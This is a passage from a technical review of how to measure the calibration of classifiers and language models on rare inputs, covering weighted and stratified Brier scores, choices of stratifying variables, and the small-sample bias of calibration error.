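| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the average rainfall it would expect if at least 20 mm fell |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises a lower forecast to 20 mm when it expects 20 mm to score better than A's forecast |
| Either forecast or the rainfall was at least 20 mm | B also raises forecasts to 19.9 mm, in case heavy rain makes the hour count |
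| A forecast at least 20 mm | B can't influence the selection, but A can keep its forecasts below 20 mm and avoid any comparison |

The same problem can arise with classifiers. If two classifiers are each scored only on the cases to which they assign a confidence of at least 0.9, either one's score can be improved by lowering its confidence on difficult cases to 0.89. Even if nobody is trying to manipulate the scores, the two classifiers would be scored on different cases. A fair comparison scores both on the same cases, selected by a criterion that neither classifier's output can affect.

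Taggart's own solution is to score every hour but divide the squared error into a part for low amounts and a part for high ones. With a boundary of 10 mm, if the forecast is 5 mm and 13 mm falls, the squared error of 64 divides into 55 below the boundary and 9 above it. If the forecast is 13 mm and 5 mm falls, it divides into 25 and 39. Forecasters minimise the expected value of each part by reporting the mean they really expect. Each part also adds up the losses of people who act when the forecast exceeds some threshold in that range.

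Weighted scoring rules for probability distributions work in a similar way. One of them calculates the Brier score for the event "the observation is at most z" at every threshold z and gives more weight to the thresholds of interest. It still scores every case, whatever the outcome. When Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, so the perfect forecast again ranked ahead of the extremist.

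Weighted scoring rules are the remedy when the concern is rare outcomes, but they don't necessarily make it easier to detect a difference between forecasts. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested a correct distribution against one with heavier tails. When the region of interest lay far out in the tail, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. The two distributions also differed outside the tail, so the many cases there carried information too.

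### A separate Brier score for each class

Rare classes create a problem much like that of rare inputs, because they too have little weight in a pooled score. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, reported that classifiers trained on few examples of one class systematically underestimate its probability. They proposed the stratified Brier score, which consists of two averages:

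B₁ = average of (1 − p)² over cases in which the event happened

B₀ = average of p² over cases in which it did not

If the event happens in a share π of cases (its prevalence), the pooled Brier score is πB₁ + (1 − π)B₀.

To see what the two averages measure, suppose that 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia. A careful reader can rule out pneumonia in 800. The other 200 are suspicious, and half of them show pneumonia. The table compares five ways of assigning probabilities. Its last column is the plain average of B₁ and B₀, which gives both classes equal weight.

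| Stated probability of pneumonia | Pooled Brier | B₁ | B₀ | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every image | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.410 |
| 0 for every image | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 for every image | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 for suspicious images, 0 for the rest | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 0.9 for suspicious images, 0 for the rest | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

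The second row is the best argument for the stratified score. A classifier that rules out pneumonia in every patient has a pooled score of 0.100, which sounds respectable, but its B₁ is 1.000, the worst possible. The rarer the disease, the better such a classifier's pooled score. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives an example in which one image in a hundred is positive and a model that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.01. The paper suggests B₁ + B₀, which is twice the value in the last column of the table, as an alternative.

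Prati and Johari also argue that B₁ and B₀ do not depend on how common the event is. If a hospital receives more patients with pneumonia, but the classifier's probabilities for sick patients and for healthy ones keep the same distributions, the pooled score changes but the two averages stay the same. They are therefore useful for comparing a classifier's performance across places where a disease is more or less common. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, B₁ is the share of sick patients it misses, and B₀ is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

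Calibration depends on prevalence, so a score unaffected by prevalence can't measure it. Suppose a classifier gives every image a 0.01 probability of pneumonia at two clinics. At one, 1% of patients have pneumonia, so the classifier is calibrated. At the other, 10% have it, so the stated probability is ten times too low. At both clinics, the Brier score is 0.98 for patients with pneumonia (B₁) and 0.0001 for those without it (B₀). The stratified Brier score therefore doesn't capture class-specific calibration, although *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as doing so.

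A high B₁ can therefore mean that a classifier neglects the rare class, or that its inputs don't allow it to be more certain. The classifier in the first row of the table is perfectly calibrated and still has a B₁ of 0.810. Telling the two apart requires checking how often the event happened at each stated probability.

### What equal class weights reward

In the last column of the table, exaggerated forecasts score better than honest ones. The honest reader says 0.5 for a suspicious image and scores 0.139, while a reader with the same information who says 0.9 scores 0.050. Among the constant forecasts, 0.5 scores better than the true rate of 0.1.

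To find the best report in general, give the average for the rare class a weight of λ and the other average a weight of 1 − λ. Each case in which the event happened then has a weight proportional to λ/π, and each of the others a weight proportional to (1 − λ)/(1 − π). For an input with true probability η, the expected penalty for stating q is

η (λ/π)(1 − q)² + (1 − η) [(1 − λ)/(1 − π)] q².

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

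q / (1 − q) = [η / (1 − η)] × [λ / (1 − λ)] × [(1 − π) / π].

The odds of the best report are the true odds times a constant. With a prevalence of 0.1 and equal weights, the constant is 9. A true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, so the best report has odds of 1 to 1, which is 0.5. A true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.08, and 0.5 becomes 0.9. The constant is 1 only if λ equals the prevalence, in which case the weighted score is the ordinary Brier score.

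This is a milder form of the forecaster's dilemma. When λ is 1, only the cases in which the event happened count, so the best report is a probability of 1 for every input.

The distorted report is the true probability that the event would have in a population where the rare class made up a share λ of cases and each class otherwise looked the same. The equal-weight score is therefore proper for an imaginary population in which half of all patients have pneumonia. We can use it to test whether a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones when both matter equally, but not whether 10% of the hospital's actual patients with a 10% forecast have pneumonia.

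In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), Caplin, Martin and Marx derived an equivalent formula for every smooth, strictly proper score for yes-or-no events and tested whether real classifiers follow it. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labeled positive. The training penalty was a weighted log score, with 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 of the weight on the positive class. Only the networks trained with equal weights per case (0.5) gave calibrated probabilities. With the higher weights, the probabilities were too high by close to the amount the formula predicts, and applying the formula in reverse calibrated them.

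Class-weighted Brier scores are still used in training. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses one to teach a language model to state its confidence in each claim it writes. The paper adds the weights because correct claims came to dominate during training, and the ordinary Brier score then encourages uniformly high confidence. But a uniform 0.9 is the correct answer if 90% of claims are right and the model can't tell which. In a batch with 900 right claims and 100 wrong ones, the paper's formula gives each wrong claim about 6.2 times the weight of a right one. For a claim with a 0.9 probability of being right, the expected penalty is then lowest at a stated confidence of 0.59.

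*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) describes a way to emphasise rare events without this distortion. A doctor treats a patient if the stated risk exceeds a cutoff c, which should be low if missing a case is much worse than treating a healthy person. For each cutoff, a needless treatment counts as a loss of c and a missed case as a loss of 1 − c. Averaging these losses equally over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. The weighted score replaces the equal average with weights w(c) that are higher for the cutoffs relevant to the disease.

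For an input with true probability η, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the stated probability p is w(p)(p − η). If the weights w(p) are positive, the derivative is negative when p is below η and positive when p is above it, so stating the true probability still minimizes the expected penalty. The weights depend on the decision to be made, and the same rule applies to cases with and without the disease.

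If a missed case in the X-ray example is at least four times as bad as a needless treatment, only cutoffs up to 0.2 matter. With equal weight on those cutoffs, always forecasting 0.1 scores 0.065, while always forecasting 0 and always forecasting 0.5 both score worse, at 0.090. Forecasting 0.5 for suspicious images scores 0.010, and so does forecasting 0.9, because both lead to treatment at every cutoff that matters. The score would distinguish them only if it gave some weight to higher cutoffs.

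### Measures for outlier probabilities

Röchner and colleagues designed their measures for programs that estimate the probability that a record is an outlier. Their split into outliers and inliers is a split by outcome, because "outlier" is the label being predicted. The same split could be harmless in another task. If a classifier predicts a diagnosis from health records, someone could sort the records into plausible and implausible ones without knowing the diagnosis, which would be a split by input.

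They want outlier probabilities to have three properties, and define an error for each:

- The sharpness error is low if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It averages a measure of uncertainty over the stated probabilities and doesn't use the true labels.
- The refinement error is low if cases with similar probabilities have the same label. It averages 4f(1 − f) over bins, where f is the share of outliers in a bin.
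- The calibration error is the ECE applied to the probability of being an outlier, with the same bins.

Each average normally weights a bin by its number of cases. The stratified version for outliers weights it by its number of outliers instead, and the version for inliers by its number of inliers. The weighted measure is (1 − λ) × inlier version + λ × outlier version.

Reweighting the binned calibration error in this way does not penalise calibrated probabilities, because the share f still comes from all cases in the bin and only the bin's weight changes. If the mean stated probability equals the true share of outliers in every bin, every difference is zero, apart from chance, and so is the average under any weights. In the X-ray example, always predicting 0.1 gives a calibration error of zero for both classes. Discarding the healthy patients before comparing stated probabilities with outcomes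 would instead give an error of |0.1 − 1| = 0.9. Röchner and colleagues also define a smoothed version without bins, which has this fault because it discards the other class.

The binned measure is therefore quite different from the stratified Brier score, although they state that it generalises that score. Their argument is that if each bin contains a single stated probability p, the mean Brier score in the bin is f(1 − f) + (p − f)², so the pooled score has the form that their definition requires. That is correct for the pooled score. But reweighting the bins by their number of outliers gives an average of f(1 − f) + (p − f)², while the stratified Brier score for outliers is an average of (1 − p)². The difference in each bin is

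(1 − p)² − [f(1 − f) + (p − f)²] = (1 − f)(1 − 2p).

For a constant forecast of 0.1 and 10% outliers, the two scores are 0.81 and 0.09. Unless p is exactly 0.5, they agree in a bin only if it contains only outliers, or only inliers when the scores are for inliers. Apart from the p = 0.5 case and chance cancellation between bins, the claim holds only if no bin mixes outliers and inliers.

The reweighted refinement error has a more serious problem, because it can give a less informative forecast a better score. When the reader clears 800 X-rays and says 0.5 for the other 200, all the pneumonia cases are in a bin where f is 0.5, so the refinement error for that class is 1. For healthy patients it is 0.11, and the equal-weight average is 0.56. Someone who says 0.1 for every image, without looking at any of them, gets a better score of 0.36. The ordinary refinement error ranks the two correctly,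 at 0.20 for the careful reader and 0.36 for the constant forecast. Clearing the 800 healthy patients removes them from the bin that contains the pneumonia cases. That bin becomes more mixed, which raises the reweighted error.

Röchner and colleagues tested their measures on 125 synthetic sets of probabilities and 231 real ones. Each synthetic set had 900 inliers and 100 outliers, and the sets differed in the spread and calibration of each group's probabilities. The real sets came from running 11 detection programs on 21 datasets. Changing the calibration changed the calibration error but hardly affected the refinement error, while changing the spread did the reverse. The Brier score changed in both cases.

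Changing only the outliers' probabilities barely moved the pooled measures, because the common cases diluted the effect, but it clearly moved the outlier versions and the equal-weight averages. This supports using those measures to detect neglect of the rare class. However, the experiment only moved the outliers' probabilities closer to 1 or further from it, so it did not test whether an honest forecast scores better than an exaggerated one.

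In a further experiment, the researchers turned each of the 231 sets of raw scores into probabilities in four ways and labelled every case above 0.5 an outlier. They then compared the ranking of the four methods by each measure with their ranking by the quality of the labels. With a high λ, methods that did well on the weighted Brier score tended to find more of the outliers but also to raise more false alarms. With a low λ, they tended to do the opposite. This fits the formula for the best report, since a higher λ rewards higher probabilities and so pushes more cases above 0.5.

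The researchers' advice on bins doesn't depend on the split by outcome. Most cases in outlier detection have a low probability, so bins of equal width put a large share of them in the first bin and leave few for the last ones. Bins with equal numbers of cases have the opposite problem, because the last one has to cover a wide range of probabilities. Röchner and colleagues recommend equiareal bins, in which the number of cases multiplied by the width of the bin is constant. A bin of width 0.05 with 200 cases and a bin of width 0.5 with 20 cases would both have an area of 10. With ten bins, the averages on the real data were:

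| Type of bin | Share of cases in the first bin | Width of the last bin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | about 40% | 0.10 |
| Equal number of cases | 10% | nearly 0.60 |
| Equiareal | under 20% | under 0.35 |

A last bin up to 0.35 wide can still let overconfidence at one end cancel underconfidence at the other. Another recommendation is to repeat the calculation with every number of bins from 5 to 20 and report the average and spread, so that nobody can improve a result by choosing a convenient number. Both suggestions apply to common and rare inputs. Equiareal bins depend only on the stated probabilities, so an analyst can set them once for the whole test set and use the same bins in every stratum.

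## How is it decided which inputs are rare?

Test sets don't label their rare inputs, so an analyst has to choose a stratifying variable, which assigns each case to a stratum. Most of these variables measure how far an input lies from a reference collection. Others rely on outside information, such as how common a disease is, or on a second test set from a different source. Different variables can mark different inputs as rare, and some rank very strange inputs as typical.

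### Distance and density in a classifier's features

Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts the input into a list of numbers called features. Xiong and colleagues take the features from the last layer before the output and define an input's proximity as

proximity(x) = exp(−mean distance from x to its K nearest neighbours).

They measure the straight-line distance from each input to its 10 nearest neighbours (K = 10) in a held-out validation set. A mean distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and a mean distance of 2 gives 0.14. The exponential keeps proximity between 0 and 1 without changing how the inputs rank by rarity, so it doesn't affect which inputs end up together when the analyst sorts them into equal-sized groups. The size of the validation set does affect the raw values, because neighbours get closer as the set grows.

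Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their measure atypicality. It is the −max log P(x | y) given earlier, and it requires an estimate of how the inputs of each class are distributed. They fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the training features of each class, with a separate mean μ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. For an input with features z, atypicality is then, apart from a constant,

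½ × the smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Without the ½, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where features normally vary a lot. The minimum covers all classes, so it can be computed without knowing the true class, which makes this a split by input. But for collections with many rare classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped cases by the rarity of their class, which is a split by outcome.

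A single bell shape can misdescribe a class. If half the doves in a collection are white and half are brown, the class mean may fall between the two clusters, where there are no doves. An odd input that landed there would count as highly typical. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem.

Both measures depend on features that the network learned to tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random outlier as stranger than a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. For the same reason, both measures could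 rate an unusual cat as ordinary.

### The likelihood of a prompt

For language models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of the prompt:

atypicality(x) = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens),

where a token is a word or part of a word. This requires only the model's own token probabilities, which is convenient because developers often don't publish their training data. A news item about Delta Air Lines preparing for bankruptcy scored 171.5, among the lowest values in its dataset.

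The sum grows with length, so a 100-token prompt that averages 2 per token scores 200, while a 50-token prompt that averages 3 scores 150, even though the longer text is more predictable. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reverses the order. The exponential of that average is called perplexity. Perplexity can still vary with length because later tokens have more context, so *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) checked its results separately in four length groups of 8,005 conference papers and found the same patterns in each. Replacing words with synonyms changed perplexity much less than it usually varies between texts, so small differences in wording should not move many prompts between strata.

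Differences between models are a bigger problem. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) treats perplexities as only partly comparable between models, even those with the same training data and vocabulary, and reports that they tend to be lower for larger models. A fixed cut-off would therefore put fewer prompts in the rare stratum for a larger model. Perplexity is also an average over the whole text. In a long, plainly worded question about an obscure village, the village's name may be the only surprising part, and it has little effect on the average.

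### Prevalence and popularity

A subject's rarity can be measured from outside records, without using the model. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested diagnostic systems on patient records covering 780 diseases. They used Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, to classify each disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million and less rare otherwise.

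Orphanet documents the prevalence of only 372 of the 780 diseases. When Jiang and colleagues counted the undocumented diseases as less rare, the language models' accuracy on the less rare group was about 19%. Accuracy on that group rose to about 37–41% once the undocumented diseases were moved to a separate group, which made the drop on ultra-rare diseases look much larger.

The gap between the two groups also depended on whether accuracy was averaged over cases or over diseases. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases. When every disease counted equally, typical accuracy on the less-rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. On ultra-rare diseases, the eight small language models scored 0.7–4.6% averaged over cases and 1.3–4.9% averaged over diseases. Accuracy on the less-rare group was 9–25 times as high as on the ultra-rare group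 when averaged over cases, but only 2–6 times as high when averaged over diseases.

Prevalence is also an imperfect guide to what a model has learned, because a disease can be rare among patients but common in medical journals. Jiang and colleagues say they can't separate how common a disease is from how well known it is. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) instead counts how often each disease appears in the training text. This comes closer to measuring which inputs are rare for the model, but it matches names by spelling, so a disease is treated as unseen if it appears in the corpus only under another name.

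Splitting patients by how common their true disease is has a more basic problem for measuring calibration. The disease is the answer the system is meant to predict, so this groups patients by outcome. If 100 patients have identical findings, 80 might have a common disease and 20 a rare one. A system that names the common disease with confidence 0.8 for all of them is calibrated, but it is wrong about all 20 patients with the rare disease, so it looks overconfident by 0.8 on that group. Popularity is a good variable to group by when the question names its subject. If someone asks for the population of a village, an analyst can look up how well known the village is without knowing its population.

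### A separate test set

An analyst can also treat one test set as common and another as rare. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on the same kind of photographs with added noise, blur, snow and other corruptions. The photographs' labels remain valid, and the common and rare groups are the same for every classifier.

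A shifted batch can still include ordinary-looking inputs. Ray and Srivastava used only the mildest of five levels of corruption, so their shifted inputs were slightly degraded. A result for one kind of shift also may not hold for another, such as photographs from a new camera.

### Similarity to a reference population

To measure how closely heart patients resembled a model's development data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them:

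dissimilarity(x) = difference between x and its reconstruction.

The autoencoder learns only from development patients, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar records less accurately. The researchers advise training it on development patients whose data were not used to train the prediction model. They count a new patient as dissimilar if the patient's reconstruction error is higher than that of 90% of the development patients.

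They tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. They treated each hospital in turn as the new one and used a model built on the other four to predict death within 30 days. The Brier score was worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. When they divided patients into ten groups by dissimilarity, the error at one hospital rose slowly through the first nine groups and then sharply in the last. Some of these differences may be in refinement rather than calibration.

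A common alternative is a membership model, which predicts whether a patient belongs to the development data or the new data. In a simulation with two variables, a linear membership model sometimes gave higher similarity scores to points further from the development data than to closer ones. Membership models also need to be retrained for every new hospital, which requires access to the original records. Hospitals can share a trained autoencoder without sharing those records.

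However, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly rebuild records that are far from all normal data. For example, if two measurements are always equal and lie between 0 and 10, the autoencoder can store one number and output it twice. It then rebuilds the impossible record (1000, 1000) without error, but not the much less extreme (5, 6). An analyst can check for this problem by testing the autoencoder on records with extreme values.

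### When strange inputs look typical

An input can be classed as rare if a generative model gives it a low probability density, but this method can fail badly on images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a density model of CIFAR-10 photographs that was tested on SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. When images from the two sets were paired, the model gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 93.6% of pairs. Splitting inputs by that density would put most house numbers in the common group.

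One reason is that density depends on the coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that a transformation can reverse which of two points has the higher density even if it keeps all values in the same order. Suppose the density of some quantity is 0.05 at 10 and 0.01 at 100. Switching to a logarithmic scale multiplies each density by the value itself, which gives 0.5 and 1. The second point is now the more typical one, although the data are the same.

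High density is also different from being typical. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 32 units away from it. A blank grey image may resemble that centre: highly probable by density, yet unlike any real photograph. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) therefore uses a typicality test, which for a single input is

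|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from the model. An input is suspicious if its density is unusually low or unusually high. Li and colleagues object that there are several definitions of typicality, that they can give very different results, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

Newer work gets better results by estimating density from features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a modern diffusion model still rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs when it worked on pixels, but separated them well when it worked on a classifier's features. The choice of features then becomes decisive. With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the reference, the same nearest-neighbour method had these AUROCs for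 two sets of outliers:

| Network that supplied the features | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| DINO | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With MAE's features, textures look rare, but the plants and animals look about as common as the reference photographs.

A density model that fits the data better does not always detect outliers better, either. Li and colleagues fitted class-wise Gaussians, the kind of model atypicality uses, to ImageNet features. As they made the covariance matrix fit the data less well, outlier detection steadily improved. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrected the order of densities by disturbing images more if they were less similar to a bank of ordinary examples. This worked even when the density model received meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests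 that the useful information came from the comparison with the bank.

Density models do better on tables of measurements, such as patient records, than on images. Kim and colleagues tested one on 47 tabular datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.86, against 0.84 for the best of 13 other methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. But they count a reversed ranking as a failure only if most other methods do better by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the model's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because most other methods also scored below 0.5. Strata based on that ranking would still tend to be in the wrong order.

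All these experiments test whether a method can separate two datasets, which is slightly different from deciding which inputs are rare. Li and colleagues argue that density alone can't establish whether an input came from another source, because that also depends on how likely the other source was to produce it. This objection is weaker when the question is only how well the training data cover an input. Density still depends on the coordinates and features used, so it is worth looking at the inputs a measure ranks as most and least typical before using it.

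### Choices that change the strata

A cut-off can be relative or absolute. *MoBayes* (2026) ranks 49 diseases by prevalence and calls the bottom 16 rare, so about a third are rare by definition. In the clinical corpus study, the rarest quarter of the diseases seen in training had at most 3 mentions on one benchmark and at most 30 on another. A disease with 20 mentions would be common on the first and rare on the second. Relative cut-offs ensure that no group is tiny, while absolute ones keep the meaning of "rare" the same across datasets. The 90th-percentile rule for heart patients is absolute because the cut-off comes from the development data and the share of dissimilar patients can differ between hospitals.

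The choice of reference collection matters as much. If the classifier was trained on one hospital's slides, a slide from a second hospital may be rare relative to the training data. The same slide may count as common if the analyst compares it with the second hospital's own slides, where it may have many neighbours. A validation set is a good substitute for the training data only if it comes from the same source.

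Measuring rarity with the tested model's own features identifies inputs that are unfamiliar in that model's representation, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable. Suppose one input differs from its nearest neighbour only in the first feature, by 3, and another differs from its neighbour only in the second, by 1. The first input is more isolated. If we multiply the second feature by 10 for every input and divide its weights in the output layer by 10, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the distances become 3 and 10, so the second input is now more isolated. Two classifiers with identical outputs could therefore have different calibration gaps on their "rare" inputs. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by this change, because the covariance matrix adjusts for the new scale, but it is still affected by differences in what two networks have learned.

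For a fair comparison, one independent network should supply the features for all the models.

| Stratifying variable | What it requires | Same strata for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Features and a reference set | Only with shared features |
| Atypicality | Features and labelled training data | Only with shared features |
| Likelihood of the prompt | Token probabilities | Only if one model scores all prompts |
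| Prevalence or popularity | Records that match the test cases | Yes |
| Separate test set | Labelled cases from another source | Yes |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder trained on reference data | Yes, with one shared autoencoder |

Even shared features can favour one model if they resemble its own. Repeating the split with features from a second, independent network shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of features.

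### Inputs with no correct class

When a food classifier receives a selfie, there is no right answer against which to score it. The probability that an answer is right is

P(a correct class exists) × P(answer is right | a correct class exists).

If 80% of inputs have a correct class and the classifier gets 90% of those right, 72% of its answers are right. Ordinary confidence usually refers only to the second factor. Jiang and colleagues found that the two factors need different signals. They used a search system to match scientific claims to abstracts, and removed some abstracts so that some claims had no relevant match. The difference between the top two scores was better than the top score alone at showing whether the first result was correct, but it was the worst of three signals at showing whether any relevant abstract was present. If every candidate fits badly, all the scores are low,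 and the difference between the top two doesn't show that.

The simplest way to score inputs without a correct class is to count every answer as wrong. The Brier penalty is then the square of the confidence, which is lowest when the classifier spreads probability evenly over all classes. That minimum is 0.25 with two classes, where the confidence is 0.5, and 0.01 with ten, where it is 0.1. The result also depends on how many such inputs the analyst adds. For example, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032. If an analyst pooled them and counted every answer on SVHN as wrong, a classifier's accuracy could not exceed 28%, even if it got every CIFAR-10 image right.

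Rewarding low confidence on strange inputs can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give equal probability to every class on a set of outliers. It became better at detecting most other outliers from new classes. However, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels were still correct.

Adding a "none of these" class gives every input a correct label, so proper scoring rules work again. They reward an accurate probability that the input belongs to none of the other classes. That probability depends on how common such inputs are, so the test set needs a realistic share of them. The classifier also needs suitable training examples of this class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and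 cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice.

The third option is to measure detection, usually by AUROC, which is higher when strange inputs get lower confidence than ordinary ones, whatever the actual values. If every ordinary photograph gets a confidence of 0.90 and every selfie 0.89, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although the classifier is badly overconfident on selfies. A classifier can also score poorly because of justified doubt. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based methods had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when the ordinary images showed objects from several classes. A classifier is right to be unsure which label applies to such an image, but its low confidence makes the image look like an outlier.

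Ray and Srivastava report calibration on CIFAR-10 separately from detection of inputs that have no correct class, and the two measures can rank classifiers differently. Their own method had an ECE of 0.010 and an AUROC of 0.802 against CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from other categories. A competing method was better at detection, with an AUROC of 0.861, but less well calibrated, with an ECE above 0.04. Reporting the two measures separately is the safest choice for a system without a "none of these" class. If the system has one, its probability for that class needs its own calibration check.

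### Fixing the strata in advance

An analyst with six stratifying variables and three possible cut-offs for each can split the same test set in 18 ways. If the splits were independent, none reflected a real difference, and each had a 5% chance of appearing to show one, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Real splits overlap, so the figure would be lower, but an analyst who reported only the most striking split would still exaggerate the gap. The study of the clinical corpus avoided this by fixing its rule and cut-off before training any model. Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution by using all 47 datasets in a benchmark instead of choosing among them.

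Fixed strata can miss problems that nobody expected. Perez-Lebel and colleagues, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, searched for regions of poor calibration without predefined groups and found them. But such searches look for where a classifier does worst, which may not be where training data are scarce. They also tend to pick regions where the classifier did badly by chance. With 20 groups of 50 cases and a true accuracy of 0.90 in each, the worst group will typically have an observed accuracy of about 0.82. An analyst can describe the suspicious region using only the inputs and, like Perez-Lebel and colleagues, check it on held-out cases.

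## How can a real calibration gap be told from noise or from harder cases?

Rare inputs can score worse than common ones even if their probabilities are equally well calibrated. ECE tends to be higher in a small group, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because it counts chance differences between confidence and accuracy as errors. The Brier score is higher on hard cases even if the confidence is right. A statistical test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, and splitting the Brier score into components can separate miscalibration from difficulty.

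### Why small strata look miscalibrated

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 200 answers with confidences near 0.9, and we sort them into ten bins of 20. On average, 18 answers in each bin are right, but some bins will have 16 and others 20, and ECE counts both as errors. The share of right answers in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 0.067. Its average distance from 0.9 is about 0.8 times that, so the classifier shows an ECE of about 0.05. With 9,800 answers, each bin holds 980 and the ECE is about 0.008. For confidences near p,

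ECE of a calibrated classifier ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × number of bins / number of cases).

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on both strata, but the larger one has 49 times as many cases, so its ECE is lower by a factor of √49, or 7. An analyst who ignored sample size would wrongly conclude that calibration was seven times worse on the smaller stratum.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the mechanism folding. Estimated errors of −0.05 and +0.05 would cancel in an ordinary average, but taking absolute values folds the negative one over to the positive side. If the true error is e and its estimate is normally distributed with standard error σ, the expected absolute value of the estimate is

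σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + |e| × [2Φ(|e|/σ) − 1],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With the standard error of 0.067 from the bins of 20, this gives:

| True error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.05 | 0.068 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

The bias is largest when calibration is perfect and has practically vanished once the true error is three times the standard error.

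The effect is just as clear with real patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model on 8,830 patients to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, then tested it on samples of different sizes from a pool of 32,000 others. They used a measure similar to ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The same model had an average error of 0.0130 in samples of 500 and 0.0044 in the full pool. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown an error of about 0.0120 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small samples could have been noise.

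The measured calibration error also depends on the number and width of the bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences were distributed like those of a real image classifier. With 200 cases and the usual 15 bins of equal width, the measured error was repeatedly large across a million simulations. However, using too few bins can hide real miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size, so no single number suits both a stratum of 200 cases and one of 9,800.

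### Putting strata on an equal footing

The simplest remedy is to give every group the same number of cases. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise malignant skin lesions in a collection with about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. The probabilities appeared worse for dark skin on several calibration measures. The differences disappeared when the researchers compared the dark-skin images with an equal number of randomly chosen light-skin images. Some of the measures also differed significantly between the full set of light-skin test images and a smaller sample of that set, a gap that can't reflect a difference between patients.

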